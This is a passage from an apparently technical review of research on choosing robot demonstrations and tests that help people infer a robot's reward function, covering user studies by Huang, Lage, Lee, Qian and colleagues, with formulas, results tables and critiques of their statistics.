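helpful(A) = n(A) if n(A) > 0, and −n(B) otherwise

where *B* is the opposite of *A*. Two clips of the car passing a slower one, and none of it staying behind, give a count of 2 for passing and −2 for staying behind. The correlation between this count and people's scores was 0.83.

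That correlation is remarkably strong, but it comes from group averages, apparently 42 of them (seven groups and six test scenes), which hide differences between individuals. The researchers also defined the count after seeing the pattern, then measured the correlation in the same data. Still, such a large effect is unlikely to be entirely spurious.

It also suggests that the best model may have outperformed exact inference mainly because its scenes happened to cover more strategies, rather than because of how it models human reasoning.

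### Adding coverage to the selection

Coverage means including at least one example of each distinct kind of behavior. Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, an earlier workshop abstract, had already proposed to combine it with a model of noisy inference. The 2017 algorithm adds a term for it:

maximize P(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of strategies shown at least once)

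The weight ν stays at 0 as long as another scene would raise the probability of the true weights by at least a small amount ε. After that, it becomes 1, and the algorithm adds scenes for the missing strategies. From the scenes that show a missing strategy, it picks the one that its learner model rates as most informative. Inference therefore gets the first say, and coverage fills the gaps. (Methods that summarize a policy by its critical states have a similar requirement, usually called diversity.)

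The researchers tested coverage with 63 more people, of whom they kept 53. One group saw scenes from the best model with coverage added. The other saw one random scene for each of the eight strategies. Huang and colleagues compared these groups with the earlier ones:

- Across all four groups, coverage improved scores marginally (p = 0.07), whether or not a learner model had chosen the scenes.
- The best model with coverage had the highest score and beat eight ordinary random scenes (p = 0.049).
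- Random scenes with coverage did not significantly beat ordinary random scenes (p = 0.159).

The paper reports the overall effect as F(1, 107) = 1.82 with a p-value of 0.07, but that F value would give a p-value of about 0.18. A *t* statistic of 1.82 would give about 0.07, so this may be only a labeling error.

Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and the learner model are both useful, since only the combination beat the random group, but this doesn't follow. P-values of 0.049 and 0.159 can come from groups with similar scores. To show that the learner model adds something to coverage, they needed to compare the two coverage groups directly, and they report no such test. They acknowledge that the 0.049 result is significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons, and even a mild correction would remove its significance. The groups also came from three separate rounds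 of recruitment, so differences between the rounds could have affected the comparison.

The test probably favored coverage, because it included each of the six interactive strategies exactly once and so matched a lesson that showed all of them. On a real road, one strategy may be far more common than its opposite. If a car merges ahead nine times out of ten, a passenger who thinks it always does will usually be right. But the exceptions are when a passenger is likely to be startled or to grab the wheel, so it is reasonable to test rare strategies as thoroughly as common ones.

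Coverage needs only a list of the robot's strategies, so a designer can use it without knowing how people reason. In the driving study, the researchers wrote the rules that defined this list themselves. Huang suggests an algorithm could instead cluster scenes and routes, for example by their feature counts. Eight strategies are easy to cover in one short lesson, but a household robot with many tasks might have hundreds. Coverage also can't include what the robot never does. If a car merges behind in every possible scene, a person is right to expect it always to merge behind.

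### When the learner model is wrong

The driving study assumed that people pay attention to the same five features as the car. Huang's thesis examines, in simulation, what happens when they don't. If a learner ignores either acceleration or turning, a teacher can at best convey the correct trade-offs among the other four features, and this made teaching much less effective. In half of the teaching scenes, a car with the correct weights for only those four features would have taken a different route. It would have chosen a different strategy in 21% of them without acceleration, and in 14% without turning.

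Ignoring acceleration affects an exact learner most. When a route isn't quite optimal under the correct four weights, the learner eliminates them, and almost no sequence of examples could then teach it the objective. Approximate learners sometimes tolerate the mismatch, and hard elimination with Euclidean distance did slightly better than the rest. The simulated results for learners that ignore acceleration also looked similar to the results with people. Huang suggests participants may have overlooked acceleration because they were watching a video and couldn't feel the car brake.

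Learners who considered a feature that wasn't in the car's objective did about as well as those who considered exactly the right features. But Huang counted learners as correct whatever weight they gave to the extra feature. A passenger who believes that the car's objective penalizes turning, when it doesn't, would pass this test and could still predict the wrong route.

The thesis also varied how readily learners reject candidates, by doubling or halving τ and λ. Learners who were more reluctant than the teacher assumed gave the true weights a probability near zero, whichever sequence they saw. Learners who were less reluctant did well with most of the sequences that the approximate models chose, though not with random scenes or with the single scene for exact inference. A designer who doesn't know how cautiously people reason should therefore assume that they are cautious. However, a low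 probability for the true weights doesn't always mean that a learner predicts the car's behavior badly. A learner who is left with 100 candidates, all close to the truth, gives the true weights a probability of only 1% but may predict very well.

### Later learner models

No one seems to have repeated the driving study directly. Later work has mostly changed the learner model and moved to simpler tasks. Lee and colleagues (2024) point out that an exact learner can't handle conflicting evidence. If a person has seen the delivery robot avoid mud and then predicts in a test that it will drive straight through, no weights remain that fit both the demonstration and the prediction.

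Their alternative is a particle filter, which represents a person's beliefs as a cloud of candidate weights, each with its own degree of belief. Each demonstration adds constraints, and each wrong answer in a test adds one. Candidates that satisfy a constraint all keep the same relative weight. For a candidate *x* that violates it, the weight is multiplied by

exp(−κ × distance of x beyond the boundary)

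where *x* has length 1 and κ sets how steeply belief falls. The delivery robot's two-step detour, for example, implies that the penalty for mud is at least two steps. With κ = 5 (chosen here for illustration) and the charging station left out, a candidate that puts the penalty at 1.5 steps keeps 54% of its weight. One that considers mud harmless keeps about 1%. If a later test shows that the person does think mud is harmless, that belief is still available to recover.

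Huang and colleagues kept the same 1,000 candidates throughout. The particle filter can instead resample them, placing new candidates where belief is concentrated, and it resets them when the evidence conflicts too strongly with the current set. This lets it track one person's beliefs during a lesson. It can also be used to prepare a lesson in advance, as Narayan did for a curriculum that every participant received.

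Mathematically, the rule is close to gradual down-weighting by reward. A candidate's distance beyond the boundary is the reward lost, under that candidate, by taking the demonstrated route instead of the alternative, scaled by how much the two routes' feature counts differ. Reward distance came last in the driving study, but that result was too weak to rule it out. How similar the routes look may also matter less on a grid, where a detour around mud is easy to tell from a route through it. Lee and colleagues' own user study doesn't settle which learner model is better, because it compared ways of testing and correcting people.

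*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) changes what the observer is trying to infer. It models a person who uses a robot's multiple-choice questions to work out what the robot has learned so far. A 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* treats choosing demonstrations as a sequence of decisions that depend on the user's current beliefs. It leaves comparison with existing methods and studies with people to future work.

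In the 2019 journal version of the driving study, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their original models fully captures how people extrapolate. They propose a stronger one based on the coverage result. If people need to see every strategy, they may be comparing each new scene with the ones they remember, as well as inferring weights. The hybrid model, detailed in Huang's thesis, calculates how likely a route is under each kind of reasoning and takes the smaller value, so in the model a person expects a route only if both support it.

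Huang compared the predictions with participants' average confidence in each test route. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for the five inference models alone, 0.40 for memory alone, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the hybrids. The best hybrid is a clear improvement, but Huang designed the model after seeing these participants' answers, and it has not been tested on anyone else's. The memory formula, as printed, also appears to contain a mistake, since it gives higher scores to routes that are farther from the remembered one.

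## Whether people infer a reward or copy similar cases

Huang's hybrid model combines inference and memory, but Lage and colleagues treated them as rival accounts of how people predict a robot's behavior. They chose examples to suit each account, tested them on simulated learners and on people, and asked the people how they had made their predictions.

### When the two accounts disagree

An inverse planner uses the examples to estimate the reward weights, then works out what a robot with those weights would do in a new state *s*:

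π̂(s) = the action with the highest Q-value in *s* under ŵ

where ŵ is the estimate. An imitator doesn't think about reward at all, and predicts the action from the example that most resembles the new state:

π̂(s) = aⱼ, where sⱼ is the example state most similar to *s*

The inverse planner has to know what each action does in order to plan, while the imitator needs only a sense of which states are alike. In support of the imitation account, Lage and colleagues cite exemplar theory, according to which people categorize a new object by comparing it with objects they remember.

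The delivery robot, with its penalties of 3 for entering mud and 1 for each step, shows how the predictions can differ. Suppose a summary contains two examples, both with one patch of mud directly ahead:

- The destination is 4 squares away, and avoiding the mud takes two extra steps. The robot goes around.
- The destination is 10 squares away, and avoiding the mud takes four extra steps. The robot goes straight through.

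In a new building, the destination is again four squares away behind one patch of mud, but walls make the detour six steps longer. An inverse planner knows from the second example that mud is no worse than four steps, and correctly predicts that the robot will go through it. An imitator who compares distances to the destination matches the new case to the first example and wrongly predicts a detour, while one who compares the lengths of the detours matches it to the second example and predicts correctly. An imitator's prediction therefore depends on which features they compare.

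Imitation works better than inferring the reward when the reward is the same for several choices. If a robot always moves east before north when the two orders are equally good, people can't infer this habit from its reward weights, but someone who has seen it can copy it.

### Choosing examples for each learner

Lage and colleagues look for the examples from which an assumed learner can best reconstruct the robot's policy. When that learner is an inverse planner, they use SCOT to pick trajectories and maximum-entropy IRL to reconstruct the policy. They changed SCOT to fill a fixed budget. If the summary has room for 24 states and each trajectory covers 4, SCOT picks up to 6 trajectories. If fewer than 6 are enough to cover every constraint, the program fills the remaining space with random ones.

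For the imitator, they use a similarity graph, in which every state is a point and the link between two points is stronger the more alike the states are. With two possible actions, coded 0 and 1, the learner keeps the actions in the summary fixed and fills in the rest to minimize

½ Σ v(s, s′) × (a − a′)²

where *v* is the strength of a link and the sum runs over all pairs of states. Similar states therefore tend to get the same action. Suppose four states form a row, each linked equally strongly to its neighbors and to nothing else, and the summary shows action 1 at the left end and action 0 at the right end. Each middle state takes the average of its neighbors, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. The learner rounds these and predicts action 1 for the second state and action 0 for the third. With more than two actions, it makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each.

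A greedy algorithm chooses the summary. It tries adding each remaining state, recomputes the predictions, and keeps the state that leaves the fewest mistakes elsewhere. It can count actual mistakes because the teacher knows the whole policy. (The printed formula minimizes the number of correct predictions, which must be a slip.)

The greedy algorithm fits its learner better than SCOT fits its own. The greedy algorithm directly optimizes the accuracy of the learner that later reconstructs the policy, while SCOT is designed for a learner that eliminates weights exactly, not for maximum-entropy IRL.

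### What a mismatch costs in simulation

The researchers ran both methods on three tasks: a 9-by-9 grid with five tile colors worth between −100 and 100, a small Pac-Man game with one pellet and one ghost, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which an agent reads six biomarkers and switches two drugs on or off. The imitator predicted actions more accurately in Pac-Man and the HIV task, while the inverse planner was more accurate in the grid. The simulated imitator used only the colors of a tile and its neighbors, so it couldn't account for a valuable tile farther away.

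With few exceptions, each learner did best with the summary made for it, as expected. How much a mismatch hurt depended on the task. In the earlier simulations in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) had found no summary of the grid that served both learners well. In the other two tasks, some summaries worked better than others for the mismatched learner. For example, inverse-planning summaries of the HIV task were more useful to imitators when the trajectories were two or three states long than when they were four. A designer who doesn't know how people will reason could look for summaries that work reasonably well for both learners.

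### The study of 147 people

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary of either the grid or the HIV task, made for either an imitator or an inverse planner. With the summary still on the screen, they predicted the agent's action in nine new states and described how they had decided. The HIV task showed biomarkers as bar graphs and disguised the names of the disease and the drugs.

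The table compares people's accuracy with that of the simulated learners on the same nine questions. The figures in parentheses are the simulated learners' accuracy over all states outside the summary.

| Task and summary | Simulated imitator | Simulated inverse planner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, made for imitators | 0.67 (0.89) | 0.33 (0.44) | 0.45 |
| HIV, made for inverse planners | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.78 (0.91) | 0.33 |
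| Grid, made for imitators | 0.78 (0.63) | 0.22 (0.20) | 0.38 |
| Grid, made for inverse planners | 0.11 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.91) | 0.37 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid.

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described imitation, such as looking for similar test results in the summary, and only one participant described anything like inverse planning. People who saw the imitation summary did significantly better (0.45 compared with 0.33), as one would expect if most participants were imitating.

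This is good evidence that people sometimes imitate, but the participants had little alternative. They could not plan a treatment without knowing what the drugs did, and the disguised names kept them from using any knowledge they might have had. By contrast, a person who watches a robot move around a building usually knows what its actions do.

The advantage of the imitation summary is also hard to interpret. With the wrong summary, the simulated imitator scored 0.13 lower over all states (0.76 instead of 0.89) but 0.34 lower on the nine test questions. Unless the paper's table has its rows and columns swapped, the test questions made a mismatch look more harmful to imitators than it was overall. The summaries also differed in format, since one showed 12 separate states and the other showed 4 trajectories of 3 states each. Neighboring states in a trajectory are probably alike, so the second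 summary may have covered fewer kinds of situation. As in the driving study, coverage could explain some of the apparent effect of the learner model.

In the grid, the choice of summary made almost no difference (0.38 and 0.37). The reported p-value of 0.24 seems to come from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.5. Of the grid participants, 27% described inverse planning, for example by saying that the agent was heading for a blue square, and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. The 20 participants who described inverse planning scored 0.66 on average, and the 11 who described imitation scored 0.27.

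That gap doesn't show that inverse planning caused the better scores. Judging from the overall averages, the 44 people with vague descriptions must also have scored about 0.27. Some people may have worked out where the agent was going, so they could both predict its behavior and describe its goal, while the rest were close to guessing. People also can't always report how they reached a decision. One researcher classified the descriptions and a second checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people classify them independently.

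The self-described inverse planners did equally well with either summary. The simulated inverse planner got all nine questions right with its own summary and only two with the other, so it was a poor model even of people who seemed to use inverse planning. One reason may be that people used features the models lacked. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the center of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to tile color. In the HIV task, some people compared the heights of the bars and others compared the overall shape of the graph, whereas the simulated imitator had only one measure of similarity.

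Each combination of task and learner was also represented by a single summary, which may have been unusually clear or confusing.

### A test based on choices

A more direct way to separate the two accounts is to give people a choice where the accounts predict different answers. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025) did this with a fishing game in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*. Participants knew how likely each of three boats was to catch each of three kinds of fish. Only one kind was valuable at any time, and participants didn't know which. They watched a mentor who did know and who always picked the better of the two boats available.

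Each block of the game began with three choices by the mentor:

1. The mentor picks a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish over one with no chance.
2. The mentor picks a boat with an 80% chance over the one with no chance.
3. The mentor faces the first choice again and picks the 20% boat.

The participant then chooses between the 20% boat and the 80% boat. Someone who has worked out which fish is valuable will take the 80% boat, while someone who copies the mentor will take the 20% boat, which the mentor chose more often and more recently.

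Levy and colleagues fitted seven models to the choices of 226 people over the whole game. Inferring the mentor's goal explained the choices better than either of two kinds of copying did, but a mixture explained them best:

P(a) = ω × P_goal(a) + (1 − ω) × P_copy(a)

Here ω is the weight on goal inference, and copying means repeating the mentor's latest choice. The researchers expected people to rely more on goal inference when they had more to gain, but found no evidence that multiplying the reward by ten changed the mix of inference and copying.

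These results support Huang's view that people combine inference with memory, though the proportions may not carry over to robots. The valuable fish changed every six or seven rounds, which gave participants a reason to favor the mentor's latest choice. The participants were also choosing for themselves. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017) points out that copying fails badly when the other agent's preferences are the opposite of one's own. But a person who only wants to predict a robot doesn't need to share its preferences, so copying is safer for them.

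### Letting people choose their own examples

If people reason differently, a teacher could adapt the examples to each person. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) takes a step toward this with a system called AI Teacher. Like the driving study's algorithm, it models the person as a Bayesian observer, but this observer considers a set of candidate policies.

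They generate the candidates by rearranging the robot's true reward weights. The delivery robot's weights of −3, −1 and 3.5 would give six candidates, including one that rewards mud, but none with a mud penalty of 2. The candidates therefore always include the true reward but may not include the one the person believes.

AI Teacher picks examples to maximize the share of the robot's actions that the person is likely to predict correctly:

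Σ b(e) × K(e)

where b(e) is the person's belief in candidate *e* and K(e) is the fraction of states in which that candidate acts as the robot does. Someone whose beliefs are slightly wrong gets nearly full credit, whereas the driving study's algorithm counted only belief in the exact weights. A tree search looks several examples ahead, so it can find examples that are useful only in combination.

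In the study, 24 people each learned about three simulated robots from up to 25 state-action examples per robot. For one robot, the driving study's method chose all the examples. For another, participants chose their own by setting up a situation and asking what the robot would do. For the third, they could mix their own examples with AI Teacher's.

Participants predicted 75% of the robots' actions correctly on average. How the examples were chosen had no significant effect on their predictions (p = 0.17) or on their understanding of the robots' objectives (p = 0.22). The largest difference Qian and Unhelkar highlight was for a recycling robot. People scored 90% with the mixture and 68% with the driving study's examples, but there were only eight people in each group.

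People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who used the mixture, which suggests that AI Teacher's choices added little. Letting people choose also removes the need to know how they reason, since an imitator can ask about a situation unlike any they have seen, and an inverse planner can ask about a difficult trade-off. But it relies on people recognizing what they don't know, and someone who is sure that a car always merges ahead has no reason to ask about it.

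### Estimating what one person believes

Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), which Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, developed from AI Teacher, quizzes people to find out what they believe. It alternates between quizzes and examples:

1. It asks what the robot will do in a few states, choosing those where the answers should best reveal which candidate policy the person has in mind.
2. It finds the candidate that best fits the answers and raises its estimate of the person's belief in that candidate.
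3. It shows the examples that should most increase the person's belief in the robot's true policy.

The formula for step 2 looks complicated, but with the researchers' settings it reduces to

new estimate = (2 × old estimate + 1) / 3 for the best-fitting candidate, and (2 × old estimate) / 3 for every other

Starting from 24 equally likely candidates, three quizzes that all point to the same one raise its estimate from 0.04 to 0.72.

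PPS also allows for people who don't take in an example. If *p* is the probability that they do, the expected belief is *p* times the belief after a full Bayesian update, plus (1 − *p*) times the old belief. With *p* = 0.5, an example that should raise a belief from 1/4 to 1/2 raises it only to 3/8. PPS sets *p* to the share of quiz questions that the person has answered correctly. This confuses how well people learn with what they believed at the start, because someone who starts with a firm but mistaken idea of the robot will fail the quiz however well they learn from examples.

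In a first study, the researchers described a robot's objective to 33 people in words and tested whether PPS could recover the matching policy from their answers to three quizzes of four questions each. For a rescue robot with 24 candidate policies, PPS identified the matching policy for 12 people, and for 7 others it picked one that takes the same action in about 96% of states. For a navigation robot with 32 candidates, it identified the matching policy for only 2 people and picked a near match for 12. Some of these failures may not be due to the algorithm, because participants in the navigation task answered only half of the questions in line with the description and so may not have held the belief that PPS was supposed to find.

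The second study tested whether personalized examples teach better. Thirty students first learned one policy for each robot, and the researchers then told them that a software update might have changed the robot's behavior. Everyone took quizzes and saw six examples of the new policy, but PPS used the quiz answers to choose examples for only half of the students. When ranking the robot's objectives, this personalized group scored 86% for the navigation robot and 88% for the rescue robot, compared with 71% and 77% for the other students. The personalized group also predicted actions and answered teamwork questions better.

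The differences are large, and extra practice can't explain them because both groups took quizzes. But each group had only 15 people, and Qian and colleagues call the improvement significant without reporting a statistical test. The software update also favored PPS, since people who had just learned the old policy were likely to hold a specific wrong belief.

PPS doesn't assume that the robot is optimal, and its candidates are policies rather than rewards. It could therefore represent an imitator's beliefs if the right policies were among the candidates. In the studies, however, every candidate was a consistent plan, such as doing four rescue tasks in a certain order. Someone who copies the nearest example may predict one order in one part of the map and a different order elsewhere, and no candidate matched that pattern.

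### Beliefs over every possible reward

A finite list of candidates has to include the truth, and the computation grows with the length of the list. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein avoid the list in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*. Their observer is an inverse planner who considers a continuous range of rewards and, as in maximum-entropy IRL, expects the robot to make some mistakes. A sampling algorithm called ValueWalk draws rewards that the observer would still find plausible after the examples so far. The teacher then scores each possible action by

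P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R) over the sampled rewards

where R\* is the true reward. If the robot takes an action 90% of the time and the observer expects it 30% of the time, the score is 3. If the observer already expects it 90% of the time, the score is only 1. The teacher plans a sequence of actions with a high total score.

The ratio could lead the teacher to prefer a rare mistake to typical behavior, because an action that the robot takes 10% of the time scores 10 if the observer expects it only 1% of the time. Weighting each score by how often the robot takes the action would reduce this risk. The paper illustrates the method on a small grid with three goals, where the sampled rewards came closer to the true ones, but it has no results with people.

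## Choosing demonstrations that contradict what the person expects

The sampling-based teacher of Choudhury and colleagues gives high scores to actions that the observer doesn't expect. Lee, Admoni and Simmons had already built a teaching method on a similar idea. In their 2022 version, a demonstration is more informative the more it differs from what the person currently expects the robot to do. A trip that teaches a newcomer a lot may teach nothing to someone who has just watched a similar one. Lee and colleagues began using expectations after SCOT, which ignores them when choosing demonstrations, had disappointing results in tests with people.

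### How people did with SCOT's demonstrations

*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports two online studies with 162 people, who each learned three grid tasks. One was the delivery task. In another, the agent chose between two goals of different value, and in the third it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for every later step. Plain colored shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects. After watching the demonstrations for a task, participants drew the best route on six new maps.

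The researchers measured how informative a demonstration is by the area of the sphere of possible weights that remains consistent with it. A smaller area means more information. They also used this area to measure how hard a route is to predict in a test, because a route that is best under almost any weights is easy to guess. People did worse on tests that were harder by this measure, drawing the best route in 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

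The area was a poor guide to teaching. In the first study, three groups of 18 people saw two or three demonstrations per task, with low, medium or maximum information. SCOT chose the maximum-information demonstrations. The groups' accuracy was 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61. These differences weren't significant, and with groups this small the study could have missed a modest advantage for SCOT. But people also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative.

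The second study, with 108 people and five demonstrations per task, tested scaffolding, which means ordering a lesson so that it gets gradually harder. Ordering the demonstrations from least to most informative worked no better than the reverse order. A third group saw only highly informative demonstrations and did better on the hard tests than the group with rising difficulty (0.46 compared with 0.34).

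How the demonstrations looked had a clearer effect. Half of the participants saw uncluttered maps that changed little between demonstrations, so a single new patch of mud might be the only visible reason for a new route. The other half saw cluttered maps that changed a lot. On hard tests, accuracy was 0.45 with the simple maps and 0.31 with the cluttered ones. The researchers made the cluttered maps as confusing as they could, so the benefit over ordinary maps is probably smaller. In the doctoral thesis *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) adds that the skateboard task largely caused both differences on hard tests.

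One possible cause was the measure of information. It assumed that the learner had no prior knowledge, so it counted a repeated demonstration as just as informative as the first showing.

### Expected plans instead of single changed actions

What an observer learns from a demonstration depends on the counterfactuals they compare it with. Standard IRL generates these by changing one action and then letting the robot follow its own optimal policy. Lee and colleagues doubt that people do this. Nobody goes through a route square by square and considers every other action, and some of the alternatives make no sense. In one of their examples, the counterfactual route first goes around the mud and later goes through it, which no reward function in that task would produce. A person is more likely to have a whole plan in mind, one that would be best if their current belief about the reward were true.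 If *v* is such a belief and π_v is the best policy under it, the comparison becomes

w · (μ(π\*) − μ(π_v)) ≥ 0

with both policies starting from the first state of the demonstration.

The two rules can give very different results. Suppose the delivery robot, for which mud is as bad as three steps, drives through one patch because walls make the detour six steps longer. If IRL changes the robot's first action to a step sideways, the robot's own policy brings it back, since going through the mud is still better than going around. The comparison shows only that the robot avoids wasting two steps. But someone who thinks mud is as bad as ten steps expects the robot to go all the way around, and learns from the same trip that mud can be no worse than six steps. IRL undervalues the demonstration for this person. It can also overvalue a demonstration by counting alternatives the person never considered.

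### The selection algorithm

The 2022 algorithm starts with a region of weights that the person might believe in, such as all those that give steps a penalty. It then repeats five steps:

1. Sample several sets of weights from this region.
2. For every possible demonstration, work out the route that a person with each sampled belief would expect.
3. Turn each difference between the expected route and the robot's route into a constraint, using the formula above.
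4. Divide the area of the region before the demonstration by the area that would be left after it. This ratio is the knowledge gain.
5. Show the demonstration with the highest gain and shrink the region accordingly.

The process ends when every gain is 1, which means that the person already expects whatever the robot could show. (The paper prints 0 as the stopping value, which this ratio can never reach.)

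In the delivery robot example, the gain from a demonstration depends on what came before it. With the charging station left out, only the ratio of the two remaining weights matters, so a direction can represent each belief and a range of angles can represent a region of beliefs. If someone knows only that steps carry a penalty, the range is 180 degrees, which includes the belief that the robot is rewarded for entering mud. The two-step detour leaves only beliefs in which the mud penalty is at least that of two steps. These span 27 degrees, for a gain of 6.8. The trip through the mud to avoid a four-step detour leaves 166 degrees, for a gain of 1.08. The algorithm therefore shows the two-step detour first.

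Once the person has seen the first example, showing it again leaves the range at 27 degrees, a gain of 1. Showing the trip through the mud cuts the range to 12.5 degrees, a gain of 2.1. That trip would have narrowed the range very little as the first example, but it is a good second one because the person has just learned that the robot avoids mud.

In the thesis, Lee explains that the gain is a ratio of areas because a difference can look small even when the person has learned a lot about one uncertain feature. But within a round, every candidate demonstration starts from the same area, so a ratio and a difference would select the same demonstration. The choice between them matters only when a designer compares gains from different rounds or sets a threshold.

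The method still assumes that people plan perfectly and rule out exactly the beliefs that the demonstrations contradict. Someone who has the right penalty in mind but overlooks a shortcut will expect a route that the algorithm does not account for.

### Teaching a few features at a time

Lee and colleagues added a second kind of scaffolding, which limits how many features a lesson covers at once. The lesson must start with two features, because a weight only has meaning relative to another weight. For the delivery robot, the lesson first compares mud with steps, then charging with steps, and finally all three. At each stage, the algorithm removes any demonstration that would reveal information about a feature not yet being taught, then selects from the rest as before. It introduces the features that appear in the fewest constraints later, because a feature that appears in many, like steps,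 is useful for comparison with the others.

Lee notes that the number of stages grows exponentially with the number of features. Covering every combination of two or more features takes 4 stages when there are three features and 1,013 when there are ten.

### A test that is hard for this person

The same change of viewpoint applies to tests. Under the 2022 measure, a test is easy if a large share of the person's current beliefs would lead to the correct answer:

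difficulty = 1 / overlap(the person's beliefs, the weights that give the correct route)

Suppose a person who has seen only the two-step detour is asked what the robot will do where the detour is four steps longer. The correct answer, straight through, is best under 92% of the original range of angles, so the question counts as easy by the 2021 measure. But it is best under only 47% of the angles this person still considers possible, so they have about an even chance of getting it wrong.

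### The study of 216 people

Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of selection on 216 people and removed four outliers. Half of the participants saw demonstrations selected by whole expected plans, and the other half saw ones selected by single changed actions. Within each half, the lesson introduced features gradually for only some people. The tasks were the delivery task, the skateboard task and a new one with two kinds of tile to avoid. The researchers told people which features mattered but not their weights. Every group saw the same number of demonstrations for each task (five, five and seven, respectively), which in theory conveyed the same information by the end.

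Accuracy fell from 0.86 on easy tests to 0.71 on medium ones and 0.40 on hard ones, so the new measure of difficulty worked. But the figures for the 2021 measure were very similar, so there is no sign that the new one is better. The study also couldn't show the benefit of fitting tests to a person, because the researchers assumed that everyone had the same beliefs and would know whether each feature was good or bad.

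Selecting by whole plans lowered accuracy on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 (p = 0.002) and raised it on hard tests from 0.37 to 0.44 (p = 0.048). Each person took six tests of each kind, so on average people got about 0.4 fewer easy tests right and about 0.4 more hard ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People in the whole-plan groups also reported more mental effort, replayed demonstrations slightly more often and took about 18% longer on each test.

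The averages for the four groups suggest where the losses came from.

| Demonstrations selected by | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changed actions | No | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Single changed actions | Yes | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Whole expected plans | No | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Whole expected plans | Yes | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

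One group was shown the most surprising demonstrations from the start, which could change people's beliefs about several features at once. It was the only group to do badly on easy tests, and it did significantly worse than each of the others. When features were introduced gradually, whole-plan selection did as well as any other method on easy tests and had the highest average on hard tests, although that lead wasn't significant. It also took the most mental effort.

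Lee and colleagues report no effect of introducing features gradually, based on statistical tests that averaged over both kinds of selection. They suggest that three features may be too few for it to help. But with whole-plan selection, introducing features gradually raised performance on easy tests from 0.75 to 0.91, so designers should probably use the two together.

People may have done better on hard tests by copying similar demonstrations rather than by understanding the reward better. In a 2021 study, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations also did better on hard tests and slightly worse on the rest. Test difficulty and demonstration informativeness were measured the same way, so these people had seen routes like the ones they had to predict and could have copied them. Whole-plan selection also favors informative demonstrations, so the same thing may have happened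 there.

### Testing people during the lesson

A lesson planned in advance depends on people learning what the plan says they will. Lee and colleagues suspected that their 2022 lessons had moved on from the early ideas too quickly, so in 2024 they added tests along the way. Their closed-loop method tracks each person's beliefs with the particle filter described earlier, and teaches one group of related constraints at a time:

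1. It shows demonstrations that each add one constraint.
2. It asks the person to predict the robot's route on a map that looks different and has more distracting clutter.
3. If the answer is wrong, it shows the correct route and works out which constraint the person missed. Someone who drives through mud to save two steps, for instance, has missed the lower bound on the mud penalty.
4. It gives one more demonstration of that constraint, on a simple map, and another test. The particle filter supplies the routes that the person is likely to expect, so that the demonstration can contradict them.
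5. If the person fails again, it continues with tests and corrections until they succeed.

The researchers compared three versions of the lesson, with 68 people per version after exclusions. One had only demonstrations, selected by the 2022 method. The partial loop added the first test and its correction, and the full loop added everything else. All three versions had the same median number of demonstrations and tests (11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task). Participants then predicted routes on six new maps per task, and the researchers measured regret, the reward lost by following the participant's predicted route instead of the best one.

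| Lesson | Average regret | Regret in the skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Partial loop | 0.29 | not reported |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Most of the reduction came from the skateboard task, which was harder because the skateboard's value depends on both how far away it is and how far the robot has to go afterwards.

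The partial loop didn't differ significantly from either of the other versions, so we can't tell from the study which part of the full loop helped. The averages suggest that tests and corrections account for almost three quarters of the improvement, so choosing new demonstrations to fit each person's beliefs, the most sophisticated part of the method, may have added little.

The evidence that fixed lessons leave gaps is stronger. The researchers excluded one of the original 70 people in the full-loop group because that person answered every initial test correctly and so never saw the extra teaching. The other 69 had therefore each misunderstood something right after watching demonstrations designed to teach it.

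People didn't notice how much the full loop helped them. They rated their understanding no higher than the other groups did. In the skateboard task, people rated the partial loop less usable than demonstrations alone (2.64 versus 3.21 out of 5), and some asked for more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. It may be frustrating to find out that you're wrong and get no further help.

Lee and colleagues suggest combining their method with AI Teacher's mixed lessons, in which people choose some of the examples themselves and their method would choose the rest. Qian and Unhelkar report that interactive teaching can reduce the time people need to form an accurate picture of an agent, and that people preferred it.

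### Showing the expected route as well

When the robot does something surprising, the observer has to remember or imagine the route they expected. A teacher could show it to them instead. Booth, Sharma and colleagues, in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, give a reason to do so from education research. According to the Variation Theory of Learning, people grasp a new concept best through four steps in a fixed order:

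- **Repetition** keeps everything the same, so the learner watches one robot act several times in one place.
- **Contrast** changes only the thing to learn. Robots with different policies act in the same place.
- **Generalization** keeps that thing fixed and changes the rest, so one robot acts in many places.
- **Fusion** changes everything at once, as in real life.

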